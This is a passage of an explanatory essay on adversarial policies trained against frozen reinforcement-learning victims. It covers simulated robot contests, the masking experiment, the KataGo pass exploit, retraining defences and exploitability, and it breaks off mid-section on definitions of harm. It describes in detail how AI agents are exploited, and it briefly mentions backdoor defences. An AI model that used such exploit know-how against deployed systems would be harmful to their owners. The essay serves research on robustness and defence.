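# Adversarial policies trained against frozen victims: harm without a model of the victim's utility

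## What an adversarial policy is and how it is trained against a fixed opponent

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program that researchers train to beat one opponent, the victim, by exploiting its weaknesses through ordinary legal moves. The policy need not play well against anyone else. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained one for a contest between two simulated humanoid robots, in which a runner must get past a blocker to cross a finish line. Their blocker drops to the ground and never stands up, and it wins 86% of the time, while an ordinary blocker wins 47%.

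Gleave and colleagues gave the fallen blocker no description of what the runner was trying to achieve, yet it is hard to describe the blocker without saying that it is trying to make the runner lose. This makes it a useful test of whether something can be aimed at another agent's loss without a model of what that agent values. The answer depends on what goes into the training.

### Policies, rewards and self-play

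A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The runner's policy is a neural network that takes in the position, velocity and contact forces of the runner's joints and the position of the blocker's joints at each time step. Its output moves the runner's body.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce such a rule. The agent acts, the training set-up returns a number (the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that many of these algorithms learn from a sequence of records, each containing a state, the action the agent took in it, the reward that followed, and the next state.

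Utility, unlike reward, measures how well things go for an agent by its own standard. Engineers may reward a robot for crossing a line and end up with one that pursues something else that coincided with crossing the line during training. One can also doubt that such a robot has a standard of its own. The reward that shaped an agent and the agent's utility are therefore separate candidates for "what the victim values".

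In a competitive game, an agent's reward depends on what its opponent does, so it needs an opponent to train against. In self-play, the agent plays copies of itself. The runner and the ordinary blocker were trained in a similar way, each against randomly chosen older versions of the other. Plaat (2026) counts self-play among the main techniques behind programs that outplay the strongest humans at chess and Go in *Learning to Play*. To train an adversary, researchers replace the improving copy with one fixed opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) call this victim-play in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

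### The two-player game

The standard model for agents acting in a shared environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game. According to *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024), Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a multi-agent version of the Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent making choices over time.

Littman's 1990s paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* illustrates the parts of a Markov game with a simple soccer match between two players on a four-by-five grid. A state is a full description of the situation, which here means where each player is and who has the ball. On every turn, each player picks an action, either moving one square in one of four directions or standing still. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both actions. In the soccer game, the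 two moves happen in random order, and a player who tries to move into the other's square loses the ball. Each player also has a reward function, which gives one point for scoring a goal and takes one away when the other player scores.

In the notation of Gleave and colleagues, with $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim, the game is

$$M=(S,(A_\alpha,A_\nu),T,(R_\alpha,R_\nu)).$$

$S$ is the set of states, $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the two players' action sets, $T$ is the transition function, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are the players' reward functions. Each player tries to maximise the sum of its own rewards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Littman set $\gamma$ to 0.9, which makes an early goal worth more than a late one.

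The two reward functions in $M$ can have any relation to each other. If one player's reward is always the negative of the other's ($R_\nu=-R_\alpha$), the game is zero-sum. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Veloso (2000) call all other games "general-sum", including those in which the players' interests coincide completely.

### What happens when the victim's policy is fixed

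Suppose the victim's network weights are fixed, so its policy $\pi_\nu$ no longer changes. At each step, the adversary picks an action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$, and the victim samples an action $a_\nu$ from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$. The game then moves to a next state $s'$ according to its rules and the two actions, and the adversary receives its reward.

The adversary chose only $a_\alpha$. Everything after that followed from $s$ and $a_\alpha$ at odds that stay the same from one game to the next, and this is all that a Markov decision process requires. So the two-player game $M$ collapses into a one-player problem $M_\alpha=(S,A_\alpha,T_\alpha,R'_\alpha)$, where

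$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s')=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s'),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

The last expression means that the victim's action is a random draw from its policy. Averaging over that draw makes the role of the victim plainer:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu).$$

The new transition function is the old one, weighted by how often the victim does each thing. For robots, whose actions vary continuously, an integral takes the place of the sum. The adversary's task is to find a policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises the expected value of

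$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_\alpha\big(s^{(t)},a_\alpha^{(t)},s^{(t+1)}\big),$$

where each next state comes from $T_\alpha$ and each action from $\pi_\alpha$.

In this problem the runner is part of the environment, like gravity or the friction of the floor. It helps determine what happens when the blocker moves. An online textbook chapter, *multi agent reinforcement learning*, describes the general approach as treating the opponent as the environment, "albeit one that has a particular goal itself". The opponent does have a goal, but $M_\alpha$ does not represent it.

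Many of the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked have a memory, so their next action depends on more than the current positions of the bodies. The reduction to a one-player problem still works if the state includes the contents of that memory, but the adversary then sees only part of the state. *DREAM* (2020) treats poker in the same way. Once one player's policy is frozen, the other faces a one-player problem in which the opponent's cards are hidden.

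Gleave and colleagues let the attacker observe the victim's actions but not inspect its network. Even an attacker who knows the simulator's physics perfectly does not know $T_\alpha$, because it depends on the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. The adversary therefore has to learn by trial and error. It receives a reward at the end of each contest, positive if it won and negative if it lost or tied. The experimenters defined this reward by the adversary's result, and the training code never looks up the victim's reward and flips its sign.

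### The victim's reward drops out

The victim's reward $R_\nu$ is part of the original game $M$ but not of the reduced problem $M_\alpha$. The reduced problem contains the states, the adversary's actions, the rules, the victim's policy and the adversary's reward, which together determine everything about the training.

Suppose two victims have the same policy $\pi_\nu$ but different reward functions. Then $T_\alpha$ is the same for both, and since the adversary's reward is also the same, so is $R'_\alpha$. The two training problems are therefore identical. An adversary that starts from the same weights and meets the same random draws will end with the same weights whichever victim it faces. Likewise, a difference in the victims' utilities cannot affect the adversary if the victims always act the same way.

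The victim's reward usually did much to shape its behavior, and a runner rewarded for something other than running would move differently. But the reward has this influence only through the policy, so once the policy is given, the reward has no further effect.

In a zero-sum game, the claim can look false. There $R_\alpha=-R_\nu$, so an adversary that maximises its own reward is, by arithmetic, minimising the victim's. But the connection comes from the rules of the game. If the rules change so that the victim gains where it used to lose, while its moves and the adversary's reward stay as they were, the adversary trains exactly as before and now does the victim good. (A critic may reply that in the original game the adversary's own estimates of how well it is doing are already the victim's utility with the sign reversed, which is a claim about the trained adversary and needs separate treatment.)

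Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process "uncoupled" if the way each player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to lead players to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by departing alone, even in games that have only one. (The restriction makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's payoffs determine the other's.) Not knowing what others want is therefore an obstacle when several players all adjust and the aim is an equilibrium, but it does not hinder the easier task of finding the best reply to one fixed opponent.

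The algorithms that Bowling and Veloso survey also differ in whether they need the opponent's rewards. Nash-Q looks for equilibria in general-sum games, and each agent that runs it has to keep estimates of future reward for every other agent. Opponent modelling assumes the opponent plays each move with a fixed probability, estimates those probabilities and picks the best reply. It needs to observe the opponent's actions but not its rewards.

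### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a Markov game with a single state. Suppose a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the frozen victim plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The adversary's expected payoff for each move is its average score against the victim's three moves, weighted by how often the victim plays each one.

- Paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors: $0.50\times 1+0.25\times 0+0.25\times(-1)=+0.25$.
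- Rock ties with rock, loses to paper and beats scissors: $0.50\times 0+0.25\times(-1)+0.25\times 1=0$.
- Scissors lose to rock, beat paper and tie with scissors: $0.50\times(-1)+0.25\times 1+0.25\times 0=-0.25$.

A learner can find paper without doing any of these sums. Let it keep one number for each of its three moves, all starting at zero, and let it pick moves at random at first. After each round it shifts the number for the move it just made a little way towards the reward it just got:

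$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\eta\,\big(r-Q(a)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. If $\eta$ shrinks at the right pace, $Q(a)$ is the average reward for move $a$ so far. In the first few rounds, scissors may well be ahead by luck. After a hundred tries of each move, the typical error in each average is about 0.08 or less, and paper has the highest average nearly every time. As the learner begins to favour the move with the highest $Q(a)$, it settles on paper.

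The learner stores only three numbers, and neither how often the victim plays rock nor what the victim wants is among them. Suppose there are three victims with different goals: one wants to win, one gets the same payoff every round and so doesn't care about the result, and one wants to lose. All three play rock, paper and scissors 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. Training against an opponent who picks at random could have produced this mix in all three, because every mix is equally good for each of them against that opponent.

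| What the victim wants | Adversary's expected payoff for rock, paper, scissors | Move the adversary learns | Change in the victim's average payoff once the adversary moves from random play to paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 0, +0.25, −0.25 | Paper | −0.25 |
| Indifferent | 0, +0.25, −0.25 | Paper | 0 |
| To lose | 0, +0.25, −0.25 | Paper | +0.25 |

The training and the middle columns are the same in every row, and only the last column changes. The same learned behavior hurts the first victim, leaves the second no better or worse off, and benefits the third.

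Littman's soccer experiment used the same kind of learner in a game with many states. He trained four "champion" policies by various methods, held each one fixed, and trained a "challenger" to beat it. Each challenger used a table with one number for each combination of a state and one of its own actions. The table contained no information about the champion's actions or rewards. One champion had trained against another learner of the same design. It won 99.5% of its completed games against a random player and 76.3% against a policy that Littman wrote by hand, but none against its challenger. Littman attributes this largely to predictability, because that champion always did the same thing in the same state, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. Two other champions, which were trained to handle a worst-case opponent and mixed their moves at random, won 35.0% and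 37.5% of their games against their challengers.

### Why researchers freeze the victim

Researchers hold the victim fixed partly for realism, because companies commonly train a model and then deploy it with fixed weights. Gleave and colleagues add that in safety-critical systems it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source program can train against a fixed victim for as long as they like.

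Fixing the opponent also makes the attacker's task a Markov decision process, which assumes that the way the world responds to an action does not change over time. An opponent that is still learning breaks this assumption, and the best policy against it keeps changing. With the opponent fixed, ordinary single-agent methods apply, and a small network can be enough. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained an exploiter against one fixed version of Solly and found that a network with three layers of 64 units was sufficient.

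Freezing the victim also prevents its reward from indirectly affecting the adversary's training. If victims kept learning during the attack, two that behaved alike at first but had different rewards would come to behave differently, and the adversary would face a different problem against each. The victim's reward would then influence the adversary's training even though it doesn't appear in the adversary's objective.

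### Exploitability

Game researchers had been training programs against fixed opponents for some time before anyone spoke of adversarial policies, mainly as a way of measuring how good a policy is. The quantity they want is exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for two-player zero-sum games in a few steps. Write $v_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$ for the victim's expected payoff when the two players use those policies. The best response to the victim is the opposing policy that makes this number as low as possible. The game value $v_\nu^*$ is what the victim could guarantee itself against any opponent if it played perfectly. The victim's shortfall is the gap between the two:

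$$\delta_\nu(\pi_\nu)=v_\nu^*-\min_{\pi_\alpha}v_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha).$$

Exploitability is the average of this shortfall over the players whose policies are being tested. In rock-paper-scissors the game value is 0, since a player who picks evenly at random breaks even on average against any opponent. The best response to the 50-25-25 victim is paper, which gives the victim an average payoff of −0.25, so the victim's shortfall is 0.25.

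In a large game, nobody can compute the minimum exactly, because that requires going through the whole tree of possible games, and Go has about $10^{170}$ decision points. But the loss that any trained adversary inflicts is a lower bound on the victim's shortfall, because the victim does at least as badly against the best response. For example, an adversary halfway through its training at rock-paper-scissors, playing paper 60% of the time and rock 40%, earns 0.15 a round, so the victim's shortfall is at least 0.15 and may be higher.

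Similarly, if a blocker wins 86% of contests against a certain runner, the best possible blocker wins at least that often, within sampling error. Gleave and colleagues also conclude that the runner and its usual blocker had not reached a Nash equilibrium in self-play, because the blocker's side could do much better by switching policy.

The method also works with more than two players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applies it to the board game Diplomacy by fixing the policies of all players but one, so that the others' moves become random events in that player's environment. The paper reports that a trained exploiter can score at least 54% against a basic version of the program, compared with an even share of 14.3%.

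Small games are the only ones where researchers can check how far such bounds fall below the true value. Timbers and colleagues did so with Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. Against an opponent that plays at random, their learned exploiters recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of the exact figure. The method's main limitation appeared in chess, where their exploiter beat a network from early in training, after 50,000 batches of data, but failed against networks trained on 100,000 or more. They believe it never won a game against these later networks and so had no reward to learn from. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the victim has no weakness, though a high win rate is strong evidence of one.

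A high win rate does not show that the winner is an adversarial policy, because a player who is better than the victim also wins most of the time. Playing well is different from exploiting a particular opponent, however. When Timbers and colleagues matched a near-perfect Leduc poker player with a badly flawed one, the near-perfect player won only about 30% of what the best exploiter could have won. It played to be safe against everyone, much as a rock-paper-scissors player who picks evenly at random only breaks even on average against an opponent who always shows rock.

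Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play scores the same as a program that always resigns. Wang and colleagues therefore report both an adversary's win rate and how much computation it needed. They also look for a pattern they call non-transitivity, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that ordinary player beats the adversary.

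## Winning by confusing the opponent: simulated robot contests

The fallen blocker comes from the experiments in which Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies. They released the work in 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents had mostly added small errors to the images an agent receives. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave pointed out that anyone who can write noise into a robot's sensors has easier ways to break the robot. His team therefore gave the attacker only a body in the same arena. The attacker can still change what the victim observes by moving that body, but only in ways the simulated physics allows (two limbs can't occupy the same space, for instance).

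### Four contests and eleven victims

Bansal and others at OpenAI had built the contests in a physics simulator called MuJoCo and released the policies they trained for them. Gleave and colleagues used four contests:

- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, as long as it stays within 3 units of the goal. There were three victims, all kickers.
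- You Shall Not Pass is the contest between a runner and a blocker. There was only one victim, so the best-known result in this literature concerns a single runner.
- Sumo Humans puts two humanoids in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen. There were three victims.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the robots have four legs. There were four victims.

Bansal's team had trained the victims for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversaries learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. Since the reward came only at the end of a contest, an adversary received nothing for standing up or getting in the way unless it won.

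For each victim, the team trained adversaries from five random starting points and tested the best one in 1,000 contests. The win rates they report for individual victims come from these best adversaries, which matters for comparison with later papers.

### Winning from the floor

The adversaries beat most of the victims, and they won more often against a majority of them than the ordinary opponents in OpenAI's release did. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper never stands up, like the blocker. Gleave told Filan that it falls over and wriggles on the ground with its limbs contorted, without trying to block the ball. The kicker then fails to kick, and sometimes falls over too.

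Both of these adversaries play the side that wins if the other robot fails at its task. In early trials, the attack worked less well when the kicker was the adversary. Gleave suspected that this version would be much harder to learn because the kicker would have to disable the goalkeeper and still score. His team had not returned to the question after improving its methods.

The adversary in Sumo Humans can't win by lying down, because a player who falls loses under the win condition, which Gleave and colleagues modified from the original game. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of contests, less than the best ordinary opponent won against each. These two results are therefore poor evidence of a special weakness, although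 it is still odd that a robot can win 62% of its sumo contests without trying to knock its opponent over.

### The masking experiment

A blocker on the floor could stop a runner by being an obstacle, or its joint positions could disrupt the runner's control of its own body. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" runner with the same network weights as the original, but fixed the part of its input that gives the blocker's joint positions at a value typical of the start of a contest. They then tested the same adversarial blocker, without further training, against the original and masked runners.

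| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

The masked runner, which can't see its opponent, does worse than an unmasked runner against an ordinary blocker but wins 99% of the time against the adversary.

The adversary's two matches use the same adversary policy, runner weights and physics, and differ only in the runner's information about the adversary. If the body on the floor were a serious obstacle, a runner that could not see it should have had more trouble with it. So the runner loses because of how its own network responds to the adversary. The adversary arranges its joints, and the network takes in their positions and produces movements that make the runner fall, without the adversary ever touching it. The pattern is clearest in You Shall Not Pass, but Gleave and colleagues report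 a similar trend in the other contests.

The masking experiment tests the victim and doesn't show how the adversary arrived at its pose. The results would be the same whether the adversary had found the right pose by trial and error or had inferred the runner's goal.

The results also rule out a single ranking of the two blockers, since the ordinary one does far better against the masked runner and the adversary does far better against the normal runner. Gleave and colleagues therefore urge caution about self-play and other methods that assume policies can be ranked from weak to strong. They also note that extra information never has negative value for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, whereas this runner would do better against the adversary if it knew less.

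### Unfamiliar opponents and the victim's activations

The adversary's particular movements matter, because strangeness alone is not enough to beat the victims. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. The victims had trained against nothing like either of them, yet these opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. Gleave told Filan that the random policy looks much like the adversary to a human viewer.

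The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker. Random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time, probably because a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. An adversary's win rate in that contest has to be compared with this baseline.

At each time step, the team also recorded 128 activations, the outputs of the units in two layers of the victim's policy network. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a cloud of points as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the activations that one ordinary opponent produced. They then measured how probable the victim's activations were under this model when it faced other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations. In a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map, the adversary's activations were well apart from those of an ordinary opponent and more widely scattered than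 those of a random opponent.

Unfamiliar states alone don't explain why the adversary wins. The random opponent's activations were only slightly more probable than the adversary's, yet the random opponent hardly ever wins outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even the other ordinary opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's. The activation analysis measures how unfamiliar a state is to the victim, but it doesn't identify the more specific feature of the adversary's poses that makes the victim fall.

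### Robots with fewer joints

Gleave and colleagues expected a victim to be easier to attack when the adversary controls more of its input. The two sumo contests allowed a rough test of this, because a humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the opponent's input and an ant's take up 15. As they expected, the adversary's win rate was much lower in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans.

The comparison has a confounder, which Gleave raised with Filan. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and it can stay up by exerting a constant force at its joints, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. Ants may lose less often because they are hard to topple, regardless of what they observe. Filan suggested pitting an ant adversary against a humanoid victim, which would help separate the two explanations. Gleave's team had not tried this because they attacked only victims that OpenAI had already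 trained, and none had been trained for such a match.

### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to keep training the victim against the adversary that beats it. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the retrained runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A second runner, retrained against a random mix of the two opponents, resisted the adversary about as well and kept more of its old skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the starting win rates as 86% for the adversary and 47% for the ordinary blocker.)

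The team then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. But they won differently, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging because the retraining seems to have protected the runner against confusion, so that only physical interference still worked.

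The adversaries in both rounds were trained with the same reward and method, but they learned different ways to stop a runner. This flexibility came from the training process, since the first adversary could not adapt after its training ended. It lost about nine times out of ten against a retrained runner.

### Later attacks on the same robots

PPO with a reward for winning has no component that looks for weaknesses in the opponent. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tried to add one. Their training objective includes the extra term

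$$L_{ad}=\lVert\hat a_\nu-a_\nu\rVert-\lVert\hat o_\nu-o_\nu\rVert.$$

$o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are the victim's next observation and action in the recorded contest, while $\hat o_\nu$ and $\hat a_\nu$ are what they would have been if the adversary's previous move had been different. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation leads to a large change in its action. The attacker has no access to the victim's network, so it trains two networks on recorded play, one to predict the victim's next observation and one to predict its action. The method also adjusts the weight of the extra term at each moment, based on an estimate of how strongly the victim's action depends on the adversary.

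This term includes a prediction of the victim's behavior but not its reward. It counts any departure from the victim's usual action, whether the change helps or hurts the victim. Wu and colleagues assume that a well-trained victim usually acts close to optimally, so a very different action is likely to be a mistake. Their adversary won about 60% of contests in You Shall Not Pass, against about 50% for the original method. In a simulated game of Pong, the figures were 100% and 90%. The improvement in You Shall Not Pass depended on the weighting. It disappeared with a constant weight, and with a random weight the win rate dropped to about 40%.

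Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the adversary's reward instead. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write four candidate reward functions at a time. They trained an adversary on each, and GPT-4o chose the best reward function as the starting point for the next round. After four rounds, the reward for Sumo Humans included points for standing upright, controlling the ring and destabilising the opponent. The adversary never received the victim's reward, but GPT-4o was given a description of the task, including the aim of the contest, and used it to decide which of the victim's difficulties would earn points.

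The table compares the original win-or-lose reward with both modified methods. It leaves out Jiang and colleagues' additional training stage, which uses the victim's returns.

| Contest | Tested by | Original method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Wu and colleagues | About 50% | About 60% |
| You Shall Not Pass | Jiang and colleagues | 51% | 80% |
| Kick and Defend | Jiang and colleagues | 68% | 87% |
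| Sumo Humans | Jiang and colleagues | 37% | 60% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the original method won only about 50% of the time when Wu and colleagues tested it, whereas Gleave and colleagues had reported 86%. Wu and colleagues attributed the gap to the choice of initial states, to which reinforcement learning is known to be very sensitive. They also averaged over eight runs, while the 86% comes from the best of five, which probably explains part of the difference. An ordinary blocker wins 47%, so an average run of the original method seems to gain very little over ordinary play. One good run is enough to show that a victim has a serious weakness and to let an attacker exploit it, but the 86% doesn't show how well a typical run does.

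Other early findings have held up better. Sumo Humans is still the hardest of the three contests for the attacker, whichever method it uses. Retraining the victim still protects it against a known adversary but makes it play worse against ordinary opponents. The runner that Wu and colleagues retrained beat their adversary more than 95% of the time but won only 16% of its contests with an ordinary opponent. They suspect that mixing ordinary opponents into the retraining would have preserved more of its skill, which fits what Gleave and colleagues saw with their second runner.

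The newer adversaries may also win by confusing their victims, but this is less clear because neither Wu and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues repeated the masking test. Wu and colleagues designed the extra term in their method to exploit how the victim responds to what it observes. Jiang and colleagues' reward for destabilising the opponent could just as easily teach a robot to push its opponent as to confuse it.

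Other recent attacks also work by giving the adversary more frequent information about its own prospects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Training for Two-Player Competitive Games via Episodic Reward Engineering*, keep a memory of how earlier contests went and adjust the reward so that training favours states that lead to wins. They report the strongest attack so far on victims in the MuJoCo contests, and the hardest to defend against. *Enhancing Adversarial Policy Learning via Value-Based Reward Shaping* (2026) does something similar in a different game, in which two armed agents manoeuvre around obstacles on a flat plane and the opponent's policy is fixed. At each step, the learner receives

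$$\tilde r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V(s),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $V(s)$ is the learner's own estimate of how well it will do from state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. This beat training on the ordinary reward alone. In both methods, the added information concerns the adversary's success, and neither needs to know what the victim is trying to achieve. (Another line of work, which began with Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, does bring the victim's reward into the objective.)

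Researchers also still use the robot contests to study defences. *PolicyGuard* (2026) includes You Shall Not Pass and Sumo among its tests of a defence against backdoors, in which someone has tampered with the victim so that a particular movement by its opponent makes it fail. A backdoor attack could look much like the original attack to a spectator, since in both cases one robot makes an odd movement and the other collapses. But nobody planted the weakness Gleave and colleagues found, which remained after hundreds of millions of steps of self-play.

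*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) tries to train robots that offer an opponent little to exploit. Its main example is a race between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's touchdown line. A robot that violates a safety constraint loses immediately. If falling over counts as a violation, an adversary that falls cannot win, much as in sumo.

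## What counts as the victim's loss

An adversary harms its victim only if the victim ends up worse off by some standard. For the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the choice of standard hardly matters, because a runner that fails to cross the line loses the contest and also misses the reward it was trained to get. In other experiments, the standards disagree. There are five candidates:

- The scoring rule of the match, which determines who won.
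- The reward that the developers used to train the victim.
- The victim's own value estimate, which is its network's estimate of how well it will do from the current position.
- The interests of its owner, who may want a strong engine, a pleasant practice partner or a list of faults to fix.
- The interests of the victim itself, if it has any.

### How KataGo loses by passing

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go engine when Wang and colleagues attacked it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture if play continued, and remove them before counting the score. If the players disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

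Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go, leave out this discussion. A program counts the board as it stands, and a player gets no points for an empty area that borders on enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. (Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version, which first removes any stones inside an enemy group that is provably safe from capture.)

The adversary claims one corner and leaves KataGo most of the board, but scatters some stones across KataGo's area. A human player would probably regard those stones as dead and KataGo as the winner. KataGo passes, then the adversary passes, which ends the game. The adversary gets points for its corner, and KataGo loses because it gets none for the areas that contain stray stones.

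Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, meaning that KataGo chose moves directly from its network without looking ahead. Even in this mode, KataGo is roughly as good as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo, and human amateurs can beat the adversary. The attack stops working once KataGo examines 32 or more positions per move. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer, therefore lists the passing trick among the "uninteresting exploits". The trick is indeed little threat to strong engines, but it is still a good test of what "loss" means.

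The team looked closely at 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the other three, in which it didn't pass. After its last move in every game, its value head, the network output that estimates its chance of winning, put that chance above 99.5%. The true chance was 1.2%. KataGo also predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by an average of 86. Wang and colleagues suspect that the estimates were so far off because these positions look very different from those in KataGo's self-play games.

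KataGo's value head was trained to predict who wins, so its estimate is better understood as a forecast of the match result than as a separate standard of loss. Judged by that estimate, the adversary would have done KataGo no harm before the final count, but the estimate is wrong when it disagrees with the result.

The adversary's value head gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning, close to the true figure of 98.8%. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, which rules out ties, so the same output implies a 1.4% chance for KataGo. This was much more accurate than the estimate from KataGo's own network. Calling it an estimate of how well things are going for KataGo assumes that winning the match is good for KataGo, and nothing in the adversary's network shows that it is.

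### The dispute over the rules

One objection is that KataGo didn't blunder and was only playing as people do. It has several features for games against humans, including a part of its network that predicts which stones are dead and an optional setting that makes it more likely to pass when the game seems nearly over. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo had learned to pass early, or that someone had configured it to do so. On this view, the adversary won because KataGo was playing by different rules from the ones that decided the match.

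Wang and colleagues reply that they switched these optional features off and that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. KataGo's training varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current settings as an input. The modified Tromp-Taylor rules were at least as common as any other configuration. KataGo's author estimated that they made up "a few %" of the training data, or as much as 10% to 20% if one ignores differences that should not matter for this attack. He independently confirmed the vulnerability.

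The reply is convincing about the match result, and also about the training reward, because KataGo's training rewarded winning under whichever rules were in force. Passing in these positions was a mistake by both standards. Only a small share of training games used these exact rules, which may help explain the mistake, but the games still count as losses.

An owner who uses KataGo as a practice partner and counts the board as people do would record the same game as a win for KataGo. This owner has lost nothing, and may even prefer an engine that passes once the game is effectively decided.

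### The cost of forbidding early passes

To test whether KataGo lost because it passed, Wang and colleagues added a rule to its code that forbids passing while a pass could still change the result. KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves left, or when all its legal moves are inside territory that its opponent can never take. The rule also stops KataGo from filling in that territory, which could destroy its own safe groups while it waits for the game to end.

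The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this version. The fix weakened KataGo only slightly in normal play. The modified engine won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both examined 2,048 positions per move.

However, the fix also makes KataGo play on when the game is clearly won or lost, which Wang and colleagues say is frustrating for human opponents. An owner who runs KataGo on a public server might reasonably prefer the version that loses to the adversary.

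The ban also creates a new weakness in a standoff called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones and both players should leave the position alone. In one example, the original engine passes and goes on to win by 8.5 points. The modified engine has to move, and it loses by 25.5. The team found this problem when another adversary learned to set up such standoffs. That adversary beat the modified engine but lost to the original. (Repeating the attack on the modified engine also produced the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of KataGo's stones and works against both versions.)

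Some owners even benefit when their engine loses, because a loss can be more useful than another routine win to a developer who wants to find faults. Wang and colleagues gave records of their games to KataGo's developer for use in further training.

### The changed Sumo rule

In the pass attack, KataGo lost under both the match rule and the training reward. The sumo contests between simulated robots are less clear, because the experimenters changed the rule after the victims had been trained. Under the original rule from Bansal's team, a contest was a tie if a robot fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that an adversary could win through what the victim observes, without physical contact.

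The victim fell over in 88% of its contests with the kneeling adversary. Any of those falls that came before contact counted as a loss in the match, but would have been a tie under the original rule the victim trained under.

The training reward is harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues describe the victims' reward as similar to the adversaries', which penalised ties as well as losses. If the victims' reward also penalised ties, falling over untouched was already bad by that standard, and the new rule changed less than it seems to. The victims received extra, more frequent rewards early in training, so no single reward function covers all of their training.

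The rule change makes the experiment a better test of whether a victim can be confused without being touched. But the resulting win rate doesn't also measure how badly the victim did by the standard it was trained to meet.

### Three definitions of harm

The most widely discussed philosophical account of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an event harms a person overall if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had the event not occurred, and benefits them overall if and only if they would have been worse off without it.

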